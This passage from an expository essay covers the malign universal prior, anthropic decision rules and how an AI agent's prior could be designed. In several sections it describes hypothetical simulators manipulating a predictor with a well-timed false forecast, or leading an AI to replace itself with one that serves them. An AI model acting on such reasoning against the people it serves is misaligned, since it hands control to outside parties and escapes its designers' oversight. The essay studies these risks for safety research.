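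A better objection is that the inhabitants' simulations take resources they could use for other things, even though the universal prior does not penalise running time. Xu replies that the resources needed are roughly fixed while the possible gains extend over many worlds, and that some universes may have far more computing power than ours. Christiano agrees that if predicting our data well requires an exact and computationally demanding simulation of our history, few civilisations may attempt it, and the prior might be harmless once it has those data. He thinks civilisations in very large universes could probably still run one. That may be so, but the argument then also requires a universe with enough room, whose inhabitants have a motive to use it for this purpose, and we have no evidence about how often short programs produce such a universe.

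### What the error bound allows

The total loss of Solomonoff's method, measured in bits, can exceed that of the intended hypothesis by at most the length of that hypothesis's program, so malign programs can't mislead the predictor indefinitely. Each false prediction reduces their weight, and a civilisation that kept making them would soon have almost none left. One might therefore hope to remove these programs by giving the predictor enough data before asking it anything important.

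However, a patient civilisation's programs lose no weight relative to the intended hypothesis during that period, because they predict equally well until the decision. Suppose the malign programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest ones at that point and all give the same false answer. The predictor then assigns the truth a probability of about 0.1%, which is a log loss of about 10 bits. If the intended hypothesis takes 16,000 bits, the lower of Hutter's guesses for the laws of physics, the bound would allow about 1,600 errors of this size. A single error may be enough if the government acts on the forecast by launching a war or handing over power.

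The bound also doesn't cover predictions that nobody checks. A government might ask what would happen under each of two policies and then adopt one. It never finds out what the other would have led to. The civilisation can therefore give an accurate forecast for the worse policy and a false one for the better, and if the government then rejects the better policy, no data will contradict the false forecast.

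Convergence theorems offer only limited reassurance. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) defines a predictor as universally reliable if, for every computable source of data, its predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities. This guarantee doesn't cover decisions made before the predictions converge. To rely on it in practice, one would need feedback on every kind of important question and a chance to recover from the first mistake. Christiano says that with both, a malign prior wouldn't matter.

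### Predictors that are part of the world

The guarantee weakens further for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about. The bound on loss holds for any sequence of data, but it is useful only if some short program predicts the data well. When people act on a forecast, what happens next depends on the forecast. No program can compute a forecast made by Solomonoff induction, so there may be no program that predicts what happens next either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of agents that model themselves as part of their environment, also assumes that the data come from a computable source when it uses the universal prior to guarantee accurate predictions.

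*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines this gap in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that plans with a universal prior. AIXI assumes it is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, and never considers that an event in the environment could damage it. The obvious repair is to put the agent's actions and observations into one sequence and apply the universal prior to all of it, so that the agent treats its own actions as following the same laws as everything else.

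Wyeth and Hutter tested this repair in a simple environment where each observation copies the action just taken. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match its action, although a person would notice the pattern almost at once. The agent fails because the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, since some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment of this kind, but Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether that also works for environments that involve chance.

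Wyeth and Hutter chose the harmful action sequences, which are uncomputable, to make the predictor fail. They don't know whether the agent would ever produce one by following its own plans. They have shown that one can't assume AIXI's guarantees carry over to an agent that models its own actions, but not that the agent would behave badly.

They favour using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random where either definite answer would prove false. An agent with such a device can include itself and its own actions in its hypotheses. This solves the problem of self-reference, but Christiano thinks simulators could still manipulate a predictor built on a reflective oracle. The oracle lets an agent model itself, but it does not raise the prior probability that data come from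 a place where an agent could receive them.

### Whether the argument reaches real systems

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the universal prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a computable world can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. They would have to approximate it. The worlds in their approximation might contain civilisations that need even cruder approximations, and so on. Defenders reply that simulators need only a rough idea of what a predictor will do, much as a chess program can choose good moves with a crude model of its opponent. That is plausible for coarse features of a decision, but nobody has worked out how the errors behave over many levels.

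Any real predictor will also only approximate the universal prior. A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It keeps a form of the error bound, but only relative to programs within the same limits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations in general lose the universal convergence that made the prior attractive. A limit on running time would also exclude most programs that simulate a universe from its beginning. This would remove both the civilisations and the intended hypothesis, leaving the predictor to rely on faster shortcuts.

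A shortcut could contain something like an agent. Another commenter on the same essay argues that a short program might predict better but have goals of its own, and could wait for a good moment to give a false answer. He offered up to $400 for an explanation of how the error bound could rule this out. The speed prior, which penalises programs by the logarithm of their running time, has a similar weakness. A program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps incurs a penalty of 332 bits, enough to eliminate many simulated civilisations, but Xu reports an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that even very fast programs could be malign. These arguments concern the more general possibility that training or search produces a system with its own goals, and no longer involve life in other universes.

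Trained neural networks are further still from Christiano's setting. A network performs a limited number of operations for each prediction, far too few to simulate the evolution of a civilisation. There is some evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a proof that in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. But a narrow network is a small circuit that finishes quickly, while the malign programs have short code and run for an immense time. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether networks are biased towards short programs in general, or what this would mean for practical training methods.

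Christiano himself thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. If a predictor works by running a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself, its designers are wasting computing power they could use to make the predictor itself more intelligent. Kosoy disagrees, because a system doesn't have to run the simulators to be influenced by them. It could work out in general terms what they would probably want, as the oracle in Matolcsi's story did. Matolcsi similarly holds that the argument doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction and that a more general simulation argument can replace it.

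An advanced AI system could therefore be manipulated through its explicit reasoning, even if no civilisation existed inside its prior. But it would need enough confidence in a long chain of speculation to override everything it knew about the people in front of it. One reader of Xu's essay doubted that he could ever be more than 95% sure of such an argument. Kosoy replied that he might be if only a theory of simulators explained the exact values of physical constants. Such a theory would be real evidence for the argument, but nobody has one.

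Nobody has proved that malign programs dominate the universal prior for any realistic data, or that they don't. The answer depends on how long those programs are, and the existing estimates are guesses that differ by far more than the margin that would decide it. There is no known case of a trained network whose forecasts changed because it contained simulated agents or had inferred what distant simulators wanted. Experimenters could look for a small-scale version by training predictors on worlds with simple agents in them, some of which gain by misleading whoever reads the output, and checking whether the predictors favour those agents' messages over a direct description of the data. This would test whether a learner predicts by simulating agents when that is shorter than describing the data directly, but it couldn't tell us how much shorter, if at all, it is in our own case.

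## Choosing actions without settling where one is

Both SSA and SIA sometimes lead to beliefs about location that are hard to accept. But an agent may be able to act well without any belief about which copy it is. Copies that run the same program on the same data all make the same choice, so the agent can ask which choice would turn out best if every copy made it.

### One choice for every copy

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) develops this idea into a decision rule. The rule uses the ordinary probability of each possible world, the agent's utility function and the fact that the copies choose alike. It does not use a probability of being one copy rather than another.

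He applies it to a version of Sleeping Beauty with money. Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to pay £x, she buys one coupon after heads and loses x. After tails she buys two and gains 1 − x on each. Suppose all the money goes to a single cause, so the winnings add up. Her expected gain is then

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

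which is positive for any price below £2/3. If she cares instead about the average gain per waking, it is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she should pay no more than £1/2.

These limits equal the credences in tails that SIA and SSA give her, but both calculations use a probability of one half for tails and differ only in her goal. A company whose trading programs all pay into one account should let each copy in her position bid up to 67p. If the company wants the highest average profit per copy, it should set the limit at 50p. Its engineers can choose between these goals without settling the dispute about credence.

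Agents with other goals arrive at other numbers. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) lets Beauty choose at each waking between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate awarded by a random number generator with probability p. If two chocolates that she will forget are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If having the same experience twice is no better than having it once, the second option is worth p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails, the chance of at least one chocolate. She is then indifferent when p is about 0.38. Matolcsi therefore declines to give a probability in such cases until someone tells him what the bet is.

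Beauty would agree to her policy on Sunday, and Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later choice. In some versions of the problem there is no Sunday, because the experimenters create the copies after the toss. For these he assumes that two situations with the same options, probabilities and results call for the same decision, whatever their histories. A follower of causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, can object that one copy's purchase doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong replies that even such an agent would want other agents, including its own future copies, to follow his rule.

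An agent should not count its copies twice. If Beauty adopts SIA's credence of 2/3 in tails and also treats her choice as buying both coupons, she will pay up to 80p for each. At 75p, she loses an average of 12.5p per experiment. Tomasik similarly warns that an agent can treat having many copies as a reason to believe in a large universe or as a reason to act as if it were real, but not as both.

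### What the goal has to specify

An agent that averages welfare has to decide whose to include. If Beauty averages over herself and ten bystanders, her limit rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number of bystanders grows. Armstrong points out that this mirrors SSA's problem of choosing a reference class. The choice is easier here because a designer can at least ask whose welfare the system is supposed to serve.

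Selfishness is hard to specify. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Heads creates either Beauty or an identical woman called Snow White, with equal chances, and tails creates both. Any woman created can buy a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 on tails. If Beauty values only what happens to her own body, she neither gains nor loses when heads creates Snow White. Her expected gain is −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, so she should pay at most 67p. If she identifies with whichever woman exists after heads, her limit is 50p. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that an agent able to change its definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

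The same analysis changes the meaning of the presumptuous philosopher's bet. In Armstrong's version, the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. If he is selfish in the second sense, he bets at even odds. If he wants the greatest total benefit, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the large universe that many philosophers win the bet. He no longer needs a strange belief about physics to accept those odds, but he still gives the physicists the same extreme advice, not to bother with their experiment.

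Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument similarly. An agent that cares about average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. Suppose each event has a probability of one half, and the total number of people who ever live is 200 billion if humanity dies out and 200 trillion if it survives. A pound raises the average a thousand times more in the smaller population, and only the unrelated coupon can pay out there, so that coupon is worth about 500 times as much to the agent. The agent therefore acts as if it expected doom, even though it considers survival and extinction equally likely.

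All this assumes that the agents are exact copies, but running programs soon diverge as they receive different data. Armstrong's extension lets agents reason from a shared assumption, such as "we will both choose the same", if the assumption comes true whenever both adopt it. Suppose each of two Beauties has a 50% chance of finding the coupon pretty, which makes it worth 5p more to her. Below 67p both buy and above 72p neither does, so they can assume that they will choose alike. Between those prices, a Beauty who finds the coupon pretty would buy it and one who doesn't would refuse, so they can't rely on the assumption. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains from cooperating.

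Tomasik raises the further difficulty of programs that can't tell from the inside which program they are. If 100 computers run program A and two run program B, each program has to be uncertain about something very like its location, and he doesn't know how it should divide its credence between being A and being B.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The AI knows its own source code, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. In the later form of Dai's answer, updateless decision theory, the AI considers every possible policy f, meaning every rule that assigns an output to each input. It evaluates each one with its prior:

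EU(f) = Σ P(E | f) × U(E).

The sum covers every complete history E, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The AI finds the policy with the highest total and takes the action that policy prescribes for the input X. X determines which action the AI takes but never changes the probabilities. If a thousand instances in different places receive the same X, their actions all appear in E, and the AI doesn't have to work out which instance it is. Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of this one.

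Updateless choice goes further than cooperation among copies. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it offers an agent $10. On heads it pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. A policy of refusing is worth $500 on average, and a policy of accepting $5. An updateless agent therefore refuses the $10 on tails, even though it knows it will get nothing in return.

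### Reaching the best policy by changing beliefs

In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor put the million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't affect what is already in them. An agent that chose a policy in advance would take only the closed box.

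In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether an agent using causal decision theory could make the better choice just by changing its beliefs about where it is. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, the agent may itself be the simulation, in which case its choice determines whether the predictor fills the closed box. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

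The choice of self-locating rule matters when the predictor is less reliable. In another of their examples, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random, which makes it 75% accurate. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, because the agent decides twice if it is simulated and once if it is not. An agent using SSA has a credence of 1/4 that it is the simulation, and one using SIA has a credence of 1/3. If the prize is a million dollars, both leave the open box. If the prize is $2,500, leaving the open box is still the better policy in advance, averaging $1,875 against $1,625. A causal agent using SIA expects to gain about $167 by leaving the open box, so it follows that policy. One using SSA expects to lose $125 by leaving it, so it takes both boxes and does worse on average.

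Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if agents influence one another only as exact copies do, the best policy chosen in advance is always compatible with causal decision theory and SIA-style credences. Cooper and colleagues extend this to agents whose choices are less tightly linked. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice, with her memory erased in between. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3. Theodora would behave the same way if she simulated Dorothea three times before each decision, copied the majority choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. So Dorothea can treat herself as one of seven candidates, six of them simulations, and assign credence 1/7 to being the real Dorothea, even if Theodora simulates no one.

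A more general method works whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour can jump in response to a tiny change in policy, then in some cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs will work. The results also show only that the best policy is among those a causal agent could settle on. Suppose two copies each receive 10 units if both choose A, 1 unit if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both are causal agents and each expects the other to choose B, both will choose B and their expectations will be correct. An agent that compares whole policies chooses A.

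An engineer could therefore build a causal agent and adjust its self-locating credences until it acts well. Because those credences would be chosen to produce good decisions, Dorothea's 1/7 would not be evidence that she lives in her sister's head.

### Choosing for Boltzmann brains

Tomasik suggests that a program should think of itself as all its running instances. Someone who measures the temperature of the microwave background as 2.7 kelvin has ordinary copies whose reading is accurate, and perhaps also copies formed by random fluctuations in regions where the true temperature is 3.1. If they all act on the 2.7 reading, the ordinary copies make sensible decisions, and the copies formed by fluctuations vanish before their mistake can matter.

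Earlier, an agent 99% sure that it was a fluctuation declined to spend 1 unit on a backup that would be worth 50 units a week later. If it instead chooses a policy for all its copies, it decides to make the backup. The ordinary copy gains 49 units by doing so. A fluctuation dissolves before it can write a file, so it neither spends the unit nor gets the benefit. The policy is therefore worth 49 units in total, however many fluctuations there are. Averaging over all the copies would bring that figure close to zero, but it would stay positive.

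This reply works only if the fluctuations have nothing at stake. An agent built to maximise the total pleasure of all observers might care about a fluctuation's single moment of experience. Fluctuated observers are so numerous that, even if only a tiny fraction of them shared the agent's data, the agent should choose whatever feels best in the next instant and ignore later consequences. The reply suits agents whose goals concern lasting effects on the world, and it doesn't show that the cosmology is false.

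### Weighing stakes in simulations

Simulated copies, unlike fluctuations, may last long enough to see the results of their choices, but those results are usually small. A civilisation in base reality may be deciding the future of a large part of its universe, while the inhabitants of a simulation that uses little compute control only the resources its operators give them. Matolcsi therefore wants the humans in his oracle story to weight the probability of each situation they might be in by how much their decision would matter there.

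Suppose an agent faces one real decision worth 10¹² units, and simulators have created a million copies of the situation, each worth 1 unit.

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Credence in being there | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| Value of each decision | 10¹² | 1 |
| Total value | 10¹² | 10⁶ |

The agent should be more than 99.9999% confident that it is in a simulation, but a million times as much value is at stake in the real decision as in all the simulated ones combined. If an option gains 1% of what is at stake in the real case and loses everything in every simulated one, the policy of taking it gains 10¹⁰ units and loses 10⁶, so the agent should take it.

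In the oracle story, the forecast favoured surrender once the oracle's credence that it was in a simulation run for the aliens passed 37.5%. If the possibilities are weighted by the stakes in the table, the simulations count for only one part in a million, so the advice would be to fight.

Matolcsi applies this reasoning to himself. While writing about simulations, he thought he was probably in a short simulation of somebody writing about them, and that there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky before it ended. But he would refuse to bet $100 that the message would appear, because money is worth far more to him if the world is real than if he is about to be switched off. He therefore behaves almost as if he were in base reality, with small adjustments for simulations in which his actions have wider effects.

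### Where the remedy fails

The calculation depends on the real decision being worth far more than a simulated one. That isn't true for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, because pain in a simulation hurts as much as pain in base reality. With one real instance and a million simulated ones, the stakes are equal in each, so the agent's choice should rest almost entirely on the simulated cases. Dr. Evil surrendered because he dreaded torture. If he had cared only about destroying the Earth, he could have ignored the duplicate, whose decision has no effect on the Earth. Matolcsi says he has no good answers for selfish agents and advises people to reconsider whether they want to be selfish.

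Simulators might also raise the stakes by promising a simulated agent a reward in their own, much larger world. In the example, a reward of more than a million units for each copy would outweigh the real decision. Matolcsi answers that decisions made in the simulators' world would then matter even more. That supports his claim that base realities matter most overall, but an agent on a small planet can't make those decisions. A better defence is that to reverse a decision worth 10¹² units, simulators would have to give out more than 10¹² units in total, which would leave them worse off if they valued those units as the agent does. This defence fails if something the agent values enormously takes the simulators few resources to provide, such as a long life for a digital friend.

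A system asked only for predictions does not weigh what is at stake. If it is asked for the chance that it will observe a certain result, and almost all instances with its data are in simulations, the accurate answer describes what happens in simulations. To get a different answer, its owners would have to change the question. They could ask, for instance, what would happen if the system were in base reality, or ask for an average weighted by importance. To get the weighted average, they would have to specify what is important and how much, which means giving the predictor something much like a utility function.

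### When the totals are infinite

Adding up the results for all copies works only if the total is finite. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that modern cosmology allows a world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Such a world contains infinite positive value and infinite negative value, and saving a life changes neither total because it adds only a finite amount. Theories that add up welfare therefore seem to imply that it makes no moral difference what anyone does, which Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

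Choosing for all one's copies at once doesn't avoid this. If infinitely many copies each save one person, the total benefit is infinite, and it is the same infinity if they each save two. The average benefit per copy also fails to settle the choice when copies fare differently, because it depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose a policy gains 1 unit for every copy in an odd-numbered place and loses 1.5 units for every copy in an even-numbered place. In the usual order, the average is a loss of 0.25 units. In Guth's other list, with two odd numbers before each even one, it is a gain of about 0.17. The agent has to choose an order before it can decide whether to adopt the policy, just as cosmologists have to choose a cutoff before they can make a prediction.

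Matolcsi acknowledges that his remedy has the same gap. In an infinite universe, the claims that simulated decisions outnumber real ones and that the real ones control more are both meaningless without a measure. The usual candidate is UDASSA's weighting by description length. If that measure determines value as well as belief, a person's joys and sufferings matter more when they happen near a conspicuous landmark, which Matolcsi finds very strange.

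Pursuing infinite value above everything else does not help. Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* explains that the hard problem is ranking different infinite outcomes, and gambles between them. Existing proposals leave a great many choices unranked or conflict with principles that are hard to give up. In his thesis, Carlsmith argues that this is worse than an ordinary counterintuitive result, because familiar theories stop giving any recommendation at all.

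### The measure as a degree of caring

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. They could be beliefs about which world is the only real one, or, if all possible worlds are real, beliefs about which one we are in. They could be degrees of reality, so that some worlds exist more than others. Or they could express how much one cares about each world. This last interpretation is possible because a standard agent uses its probabilities only by multiplying them by utilities, and the products don't show which factor was a belief and which was a value.

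Dai finds all four readings arbitrary, because a prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance but any particular prior contains information. A universal prior, for example, depends on the choice of computer. He leans towards the fourth because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that this adds another hard problem to those that values already present.

Tomasik treats quantum mechanics in this way. After an experiment with a 90% chance of one result and a 10% chance of another, versions of the experimenter see each result in different branches. In his view, she should act mainly for the sake of the branch with the likelier result because she values it nine times as much as the other, not because she is probably in it.

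A commenter on Dai's essay objected that if priors are a matter of taste, a creationist and an atheist differ only in what they care about, and anyone may as well adopt a prior on which all their wishes come true. Dai asked in reply whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds were real. If not, Dai argued, he already cares about other worlds, mostly simple ones, and can still make mistakes about how to help them. This describes most people fairly well, but it is no argument against someone who cares only about worlds where the ticket wins.

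Under this reading, evidence also affects which worlds an agent acts for, by indicating which ones its choices can influence. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his concern to worlds singled out by their mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to many other kinds, such as the most dramatic or most just worlds. He nevertheless ends up acting almost entirely for the simple ones. He sees no dragons flying past his window, and everything falls at the same rate, so his choices could affect the most dramatic world only indirectly, if at all. He also has little idea what would do good there. After several such steps, he estimates that 99% of his influence on what he values comes through simple worlds, though he says the numbers are more or less made up.

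An agent that asks where its actions have effects can therefore behave much like one that learns from evidence. In Matolcsi's case, this depends on spreading the other 99.9% of the agent's concern over thousands of possibilities. If the agent instead gave half its concern to a world where a deity disguises everything as ordinary physics, it would never see anything that made it act differently. A designer who chooses the measure is then partly choosing the system's goals, and data will not correct a bad choice.

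### Bounded utility and what it costs

A designer can also bound the utility of any outcome. Armstrong notes that his theory handles infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded. A bound also protects an agent from bribes, since no simulator can offer more utility than the maximum.

But a limit on the total doesn't by itself end the paralysis. If the agent adds up welfare and stops at a maximum, every world with infinitely many happy people and no unhappy ones scores the maximum, and the agent is indifferent between them. Matolcsi instead weights places and times in several ways and sets a separate limit for each weighting. One weighting might cover all of space and time, with a small discount for later eras, and carry 2% of his total concern. A universe filled with joy under that weighting counts for the full 2%, and a partly filled one counts for proportionately less. The 2% stays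 the same if he learns that there are a hundred times as many stars as he thought. This method ranks infinite worlds, but only because the weighting is itself a measure.

A drawback of a bounded utility function is that the value of helping someone depends on how many people live far away. Suppose utility is n / (n + 10¹²), where n is the number of happy lives. Saving a billion lives adds about 0.00025 if there are already a trillion happy lives, and about 0.000000001 if there are a thousand trillion. The same rescue is worth roughly 250,000 times less in the second case, even if all the additional people live in other galaxies. An agent with this utility function would risk far more for a rescue if it believed that the universe was small, so its views on cosmology would affect its decisions about people nearby.

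A limit can also undo Matolcsi's remedy for simulations, which works because the real decision is worth so much. If the designer caps the value of any single decision at 100,000 units, the real decision in the table counts for 100,000 while the simulated ones still count for a million, so the simulations determine what the agent does. A limit low enough to make bribes harmless may therefore also let simulated copies control the agent's choice.

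### Agents that stop learning too early

An updateless agent never revises the weights in its prior, whether they express belief or concern, so any difference between those weights and what its designers believe or care about is permanent. Wyeth also objects to building such agents because they give up real benefits for the sake of universes that their designers already know are not ours. He considers this malign in about the same sense that Christiano argues the universal prior is malign.

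For example, suppose the designers see the predictor's coin land tails before they build the agent, but give the agent a prior on which heads and tails are equally likely. The agent will refuse the $10 to earn $1,000 in a world that the designers know doesn't exist. If the predictor instead demanded $10 on tails, the agent would pay, and might keep paying each time the predictor returned with another demand based on the same coin. With a universal prior, the agent could give up resources in this world in the same way for the sake of a vast number of other possible worlds.

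Supporters of updateless choice argue that any capable agent would rewrite itself to be updateless if it could, so designers may as well build it that way. Wyeth agrees that an agent would want to do this for its future decisions, but sees no reason for it to discard what it has already learned. His *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) argues more broadly that consistency, taken to extremes, can conflict with learning.

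He recommends that an AI system keep updating at least until it knows as much as its designers. They could prevent it from changing its own code until then, or design it not to want to, for example by having it trust only them to make such changes. He similarly advises people who want to be updateless to start from what they believe now. They have lost little by waiting, because hardly anyone meets a predictor of this kind. Software may meet such predictors more often, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it on a test case before deciding how to treat it.

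Wyeth's objection applies to ignoring what one has learned about the world, and Beauty never does that. She has the same evidence at every waking, so she can choose one price for all of them and still learn from anything that distinguishes one waking from another. An AI system could likewise choose jointly for the copies that share its current data while updating on those data in the ordinary way. It would take the $10 after seeing tails, so it would do worse on average than an updateless agent if such predictors turned out to be common.

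## Which cosmological fixes work in the design of an agent

An agent that chooses one policy for all its copies still needs a prior, and in a large enough universe it also needs a limit on what it adds up. Cosmologists needed both too. They tried cutting off the count at a certain time, restricting it to a causal patch, and discarding measures that contradict observation. Some also refused to believe theories that undermine their own evidence, or treated our typicality as a hypothesis to test. An engineer could build a counterpart of each repair into an agent.

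Part of this parallel comes from the literature. Dorr and Arntzenius treat a measure as a prior over locations, and Srednicki and Hartle test typicality together with the physical theory. The other pairings and all the judgments below are inferences by analogy, since the cosmologists were not writing about agent design.

### Five repairs and three cases

In a universe full of Boltzmann brains, an agent should trust its logs enough to make a backup that will be useful next week. An agent that doubles every hour should correctly estimate the odds that it is a recent copy. Ordinary counting already gives it the right odds, so this case tests whether a fix breaks reasoning that already works. If simulators have copied an agent a million times to influence one real decision, the agent should decide as it would have without the simulations.

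| Repair, as built into an agent | Boltzmann brains | Hourly doubling | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon or discount | Works if dated from the big bang | Works if it outlasts the copying | Makes things worse |
| Counting only what the agent can observe or affect | Works for choices, not beliefs | Works for copies in contact | Fails |
| Testing priors on known cases | Works if the designers run the test | Works | Fails |
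| Ban on unstable beliefs | Works, but resists evidence | No benefit, and can mislead | Fails |
| Typicality as a hypothesis | Works if the agent trusts its memory | Works for nearly all copies | Leaves the prior odds unchanged |

Observers produced by random fluctuations become numerous only in the extremely distant future, so an agent that stops counting observers at a trillion years can ignore them. The cutoff has to be measured from a fixed event such as the big bang. If the agent instead discounts from the present moment, a fluctuation would do the same and give its own moment full weight, however late it comes. The designer also has to keep the cutoff fixed, because moving it outward to take a limit, as a cosmologist would, brings the fluctuations back. That means accepting that nobody after the cutoff matters.

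A horizon that falls too early overstates the share of young instances in the doubling case. When copying stopped at hour 40 and the instances ran for another week, instances under an hour old accounted for only 0.6% of the total running time. Ending the count a day after copying stopped raises that share to 4%. A discount can also be too weak. With a discount of 10% an hour, the weight of a population that doubles every hour still grows by a factor of 1.8 each hour, so the newest instances dominate, as the youngest regions did under the proper-time cutoff.

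A short horizon makes an agent more vulnerable to simulators. An agent that weighs stakes over the long run could disregard a million simulated decisions worth 1 unit each because the real decision is worth 10¹² units. But if those 10¹² units arrive evenly over a billion years and the agent counts only the first year, it values the real decision at only 1,000 units. The simulators can deliver their million units within a day, so they control the choice.

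Counting only what the agent can affect solves the backup case, because a fluctuation dissolves before it affects anything, but it doesn't tell the agent what to believe. The agent can't draw a causal patch around its own path through space and time without knowing which path that is. If it is a fluctuation, it is at the centre of its own patch. In the doubling case, instances on one network can observe one another and count correctly, but an instance on a sealed machine would count only itself and learn nothing about its age. Unlike distant regions of the universe, which can't cross a horizon, simulators can put themselves inside the patch. They read the output of every simulated copy and can reward it, so a simulated agent affects them more directly than it affects anyone else.

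Designers can adapt the elimination of measures into a test before release by putting the agent in situations where they know the answer and discarding any prior that fails. For example, they can give it genuine logs and see whether it makes the backup. The agent couldn't rely on such a test alone, because it would have to trust its memory of the result, but the designers know that the machine in front of them is not a fluctuation. Doubling is easier to test. After ten doublings there are 1,024 instances, 512 of them new. Suppose the designers ask each instance how likely it is to be new and score the answers by log loss. A prior that assigns 50% loses 1,024 bits in total, and one that assigns 90% loses about 1,779.

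This method risks producing ad hoc fixes. Bousso and colleagues describe an earlier measure that predicted with probability 1 that we should be Boltzmann brains. They thought a later refinement complicated the measure and seemed ad hoc. A designer who patches a prior after every failed test may likewise end up with one that passes those tests but few others. None of the tests can detect simulators, because simulators supply accurate data until the decision they care about.

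A designer could ban unstable beliefs by giving almost no prior weight to hypotheses on which the agent's records are random. This deals with Boltzmann brains, but hardly any evidence could then make the agent accept a Boltzmann-brain cosmology. In the doubling case, the result depends on how the ban is worded. A ban on random records has no effect, because a new copy's logs are accurate about the world. But a new copy also remembers days of work it never did. If the ban covers every hypothesis on which those memories belong to another instance, all 1,024 instances will be sure that they are the original, and 1,023 will be wrong. Simulators can get around the ban by keeping the agent's records accurate.

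An agent that treats typicality as a hypothesis considers several rules for weighing its possible locations and learns which one predicts best. If it trusts its memory, one more second of orderly experience lets it reject the rule under which it is almost certainly a fluctuation. In the doubling case, one rule might weigh all 1,024 instances equally while another puts all the weight on the original. The 1,023 copies reject the second rule when they look up their start times. The original's odds on the second rule over the first rise by a factor of 1,024, so one instance draws the wrong conclusion. As long as simulators supply accurate data, rules that allow for simulation make the same predictions as rules that don't, so the agent keeps the odds between them that its designers set.

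### Opponents that adapt

Random fluctuations form brains at the same rate whatever rule an agent uses to weigh them, so a designer who finds a rule that handles them needs no further defense against them. But simulators can study the rule and adapt to it. They can operate within the agent's horizon and patch, pass its tests, and keep its records consistent.

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes how the simulators might finally intervene. They lead the AI to predict that something horrible will happen unless it replaces itself with a different AI, and something wonderful if it does. The AI replaces itself, and nothing wonderful happens in the real world. This refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new AI is serving the simulators. In a version Filan adds, the AI expects disaster if it departs from a prescribed plan, so it never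 does, and the hypothesis is never refuted.

Evidence easily rules out a bad cosmological measure because its predictions are badly wrong. The hypothesis that the agent is in a simulation need not make any wrong predictions until the simulators intervene. Before then, simulators can give that hypothesis more weight only through the agent's prior, by running more copies of the agent if it counts copies, or by using a shorter program if it weights programs by length.

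A repair can still work against simulators if it relies on something they can't change. Examples are a prior that ignores the number of copies and a settled policy of not responding to them. Keeping actions reversible would also help, because the simulators would lose their influence after their first false prediction, while the designers could still undo the damage.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a general reason to rely on the prior. He imagines having all his experiences of typing in a café while actually being Napoleon on a battlefield. His evidence doesn't rule this out, but the scenario deserves negligible credence. In a Bayesian framework, it must therefore have had a very low probability before any evidence came in. Simulations are harder to dismiss, because an agent may have positive reasons to think that simulators exist.

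### Looking for one's own program in the universe

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) aims to remove the advantage that a universal prior gives to simulators. An agent that predicts its own camera images needs a bridge rule to translate physics into pixels, and simulators can make this rule shorter than it is in the real world.

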